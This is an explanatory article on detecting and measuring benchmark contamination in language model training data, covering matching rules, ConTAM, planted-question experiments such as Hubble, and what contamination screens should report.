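Singh and colleagues tested four rules that each score a question from 0 to 1. Two invented questions of 40 tokens each illustrate how three of these rules work. Three separate 8-token phrases from the first question appear in different documents, while an unbroken 24-token passage from the second appears in a single document.

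| Score | Three scattered phrases | One long passage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens in any matching run of 8 or more | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of the question's 8-token runs that match | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Share of tokens in the longest matching run | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first rule does not distinguish stock phrases from real copying. The fourth is similar but allows a few mismatched tokens, which helps it find lightly edited copies.

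The minimum match length matters at least as much as the matching rule. Suppose the training data contain a copy of a question with every twelfth token changed. The longest unbroken match is 11 tokens, so a search for runs of 13 finds nothing, while a search for runs of 8 finds most of the question. Singh and colleagues report that requiring runs longer than 8 tokens, or more than one occurrence in the training data, produced many misses.

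ConTAM compares contamination rules by their apparent effect on scores, because there was no list of truly contaminated questions to check them against. It subtracts a model's accuracy on the questions a rule marks as clean from its accuracy on the whole benchmark. If a model scores 60% on 1,000 questions and 52% on the 500 clean ones, the estimated gain from contamination is 8 points. Dividing this by the standard error for 500 questions, about 2.2 points, gives about 3.7. For each model and benchmark, ConTAM uses the threshold that makes this ratio largest.

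They applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search: three Pythia models and four from Meta's first Llama series. With the longest-run rule, they found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 33 to 37 under the other rules. Only the longest-run rule showed a significant gain on GSM8K. For eight of the benchmarks, more than half the questions on average counted as contaminated in the Llama data. In the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval and at least 10 on MMLU.

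These gains may be overestimates. Questions that appear widely on the web may be easier, so a model could do better on them without having memorised anything. Choosing the threshold with the strongest result adds to the bias. Wei and colleagues tested this way of choosing a threshold in their spiking simulations, using detector scores in place of text matches. It reduced the error from 13.1 points to 2.1 with heavy random contamination, but increased it from 1.8 points to 7.4 with only one copy.

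The method can also give false reassurance. The Pythia models showed no significant gain on GSM8K, MBPP or MATH under any rule, although the most lenient settings matched up to about 90% of the questions. Many of those matches were probably stock phrases, but the models may also have been too weak to benefit from real copies. ConTAM tests for contamination that raised a particular model's score, but a researcher choosing a starting model also cares about exposure that might matter after further training.

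A lenient search works better for that purpose. It flags a question if any run of 8 tokens from it appears even once in the training data, and a person reads the doubtful matches. False alarms do little harm, because the researcher can drop individual questions and keep the model. Dropping half of GSM8K's test questions would still leave about 660. The search would still miss paraphrases and translations.

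### Models trained with planted questions

Researchers have the most control over a model's exposure when they train the model themselves or borrow one from others who have trained their own. One recent project gave up some scale for more control, and another did the opposite.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Wei and colleagues (Hubble) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million | 1 and 8 billion |
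| Training text | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 or 500 billion tokens |
| Planted benchmark text | The whole MATH test set | Random questions from seven benchmarks |
| Copies | 0 to 3,162, one dose per model | 0 to 256, all doses in one model |
| Clean comparison | A model with no copies | An identical model without the planted text |

Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each dose, so questions planted at one dose could not affect results at another. Training that many models takes a lot of compute, which kept their models small. Wei and colleagues put every dose into the same model. To check whether different kinds of planted text interfered with each other, they trained three more models, one with only the benchmarks, one with only copyrighted-style passages and one with only personal information. They found little interference.

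The number of copies is a poor measure of exposure when training runs differ so much in length. MATH's test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so when Schaeffer and colleagues saw accuracy jump at around 100 copies, the test set made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 21% of the smallest's. A single copy made up 0.02% of the largest model's training text, a slightly larger share than all the planted text made up in the larger Hubble corpus. One copy among trillions of tokens should not be expected to affect prediction error as sharply as one copy did in these experiments.

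Their results also show that the measured effect depends heavily on how a model chooses its tokens. At temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable token, heavily contaminated models could recite whole solutions. Raising the temperature to 1, which makes the choice more random, reduced accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in those models and about 2 in lightly contaminated ones. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, since each token is another chance to deviate from the memorised text. Inflation figures from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the temperature is reported.

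Even when the training data is known, scoring errors can make the baseline wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. They helped fix the program and warn that scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

Hubble is more useful as a source of starting models. Its standard versions were not trained on the planted questions, at least in forms that the document search could match. Wei and colleagues inspected the removed documents and found that nearly all were real matches, but this does not measure how many matches the search missed. They also tested the contaminated models on held-back questions from the same benchmarks. Those models showed small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, but did worse on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. When the researchers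 planted WinoGrande questions in one format and tested the model on them in another, accuracy was lower than on unseen questions.

A researcher could repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment with a standard Hubble model and be far more confident about what the model had seen in training. The experiment would cover only MMLU, the one benchmark the two projects share, and its base model would have been trained on a thirtieth as much text as Llama 3. Most groups can't train a new suite, since Hubble took about 200,000 GPU hours, but they could use its existing pairs of standard and contaminated models to test the dilution formula directly. They would deliberately contaminate both models in a pair in the same way, then check whether the measured gain is smaller in the previously contaminated model by the predicted amount.

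### Claiming only the added effect

A researcher who can't establish the starting model's history can make a claim that doesn't depend on it. Shihab and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M. They point out that training on the Pile doesn't guarantee that the model had never seen SQuAD, so they claim only the additional effect of the questions they planted. Both copies in each paired run had the same earlier exposure, so any difference between them beyond random variation must come from the planted text.

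This is enough to show that an effect exists in that model. If planted questions raise accuracy by 10 points more than other questions of the same kind do, memorising them had some effect, regardless of any prior exposure. It is often also enough to compare treatments, since their order does not change if prior exposure shrinks every treatment's effect by the same proportion.

The dilution formula matters again once the researcher wants to say how large the effect would be in a clean model. If prior exposure can have removed at most a share *b* of the effect, and has not made relearning easier, then

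measured effect ≤ true effect ≤ measured effect / (1 − *b*)

A measured inflation of 31.5 points gives a range of 31.5 to 35 if *b* is 0.1, and 31.5 to 45 if *b* is 0.3. The value of *b* can come from, for example, a corpus search or a detector with measured power, but not from a pass on a detector of unknown power.

Comparisons between models or benchmarks need the same caution, because *b* may differ for each model-benchmark pair. Null results also need it, because if prior exposure has removed 30% of an effect, an experiment needs about twice as many runs to detect what remains. "No significant improvement" may only mean that the remaining improvement was too small for the experiment to detect.

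The narrower claim also doesn't apply to fidelity, which involves no deliberate contamination and so has no added effect to isolate. Sun and colleagues could have restated their resistance results as this narrower claim, but not the conflict between resistance and fidelity.

### What a study that screens should report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the screen and judge what it could have missed. Sun and colleagues publish every score and threshold, which is more than most studies do. They do not give *k* for Min-K% Prob or the number of shards and shuffles for the order test, all of which affect the scores. A study should also state where each threshold came from and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the candidates' results.

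Power belongs next to every pass, with the dose. "The order test flagged 2 of 14 copies that had read the benchmark four times in its published order" is far more useful than "the model passed the order test". Shihab and colleagues argue that a negative result can be interpreted only alongside the detector's efficacy, the number of items and the results of four checks:

- A classifier that sees only the text cannot separate the seen items from the unseen ones.
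- Scores on clean items stay the same from one run to another.
- The scores of seen and unseen items do not shift as the exposed fraction changes.
- Near-duplicates and repeated answers to one question do not count as separate items.

They also decided in advance to give up a general claim about predicting sample sizes if the typical error exceeded a factor of 2. The typical error in their first test was a factor of 2.23, so they withdrew the claim.

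Readers can use near misses and exclusions to recalculate the results under a different rule. Here is the average accuracy gain from mild contamination, in percentage points, recalculated from Sun and colleagues' published figures with the order test's threshold at 0.10 instead of 0.05.

| Benchmark | The ten models kept | Newly flagged pairs removed | Newly flagged models removed |
|---|---|---|---|
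| ARC-Challenge | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 18.1 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| GSM8K | 11.5 | 11.4 | 20.2 |

Removing pairs changes little, but removing whole models nearly doubles the gain on GSM8K, even though five of the six models removed had passed the stricter test on that benchmark. Most of the increase comes from vicuna-7b-v1.5, which gained 37.1 points and now makes up a quarter of the sample instead of a tenth. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the looser screen had let in contaminated models that diluted the effect.

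The same calculation can't be done for the four models that the original screen excluded, because Sun and colleagues never contaminated them. Contaminating them would have added 40 training runs to the 100 already made. It would also have tested the flags by showing whether the flagged pairs gained less than similar unflagged ones.
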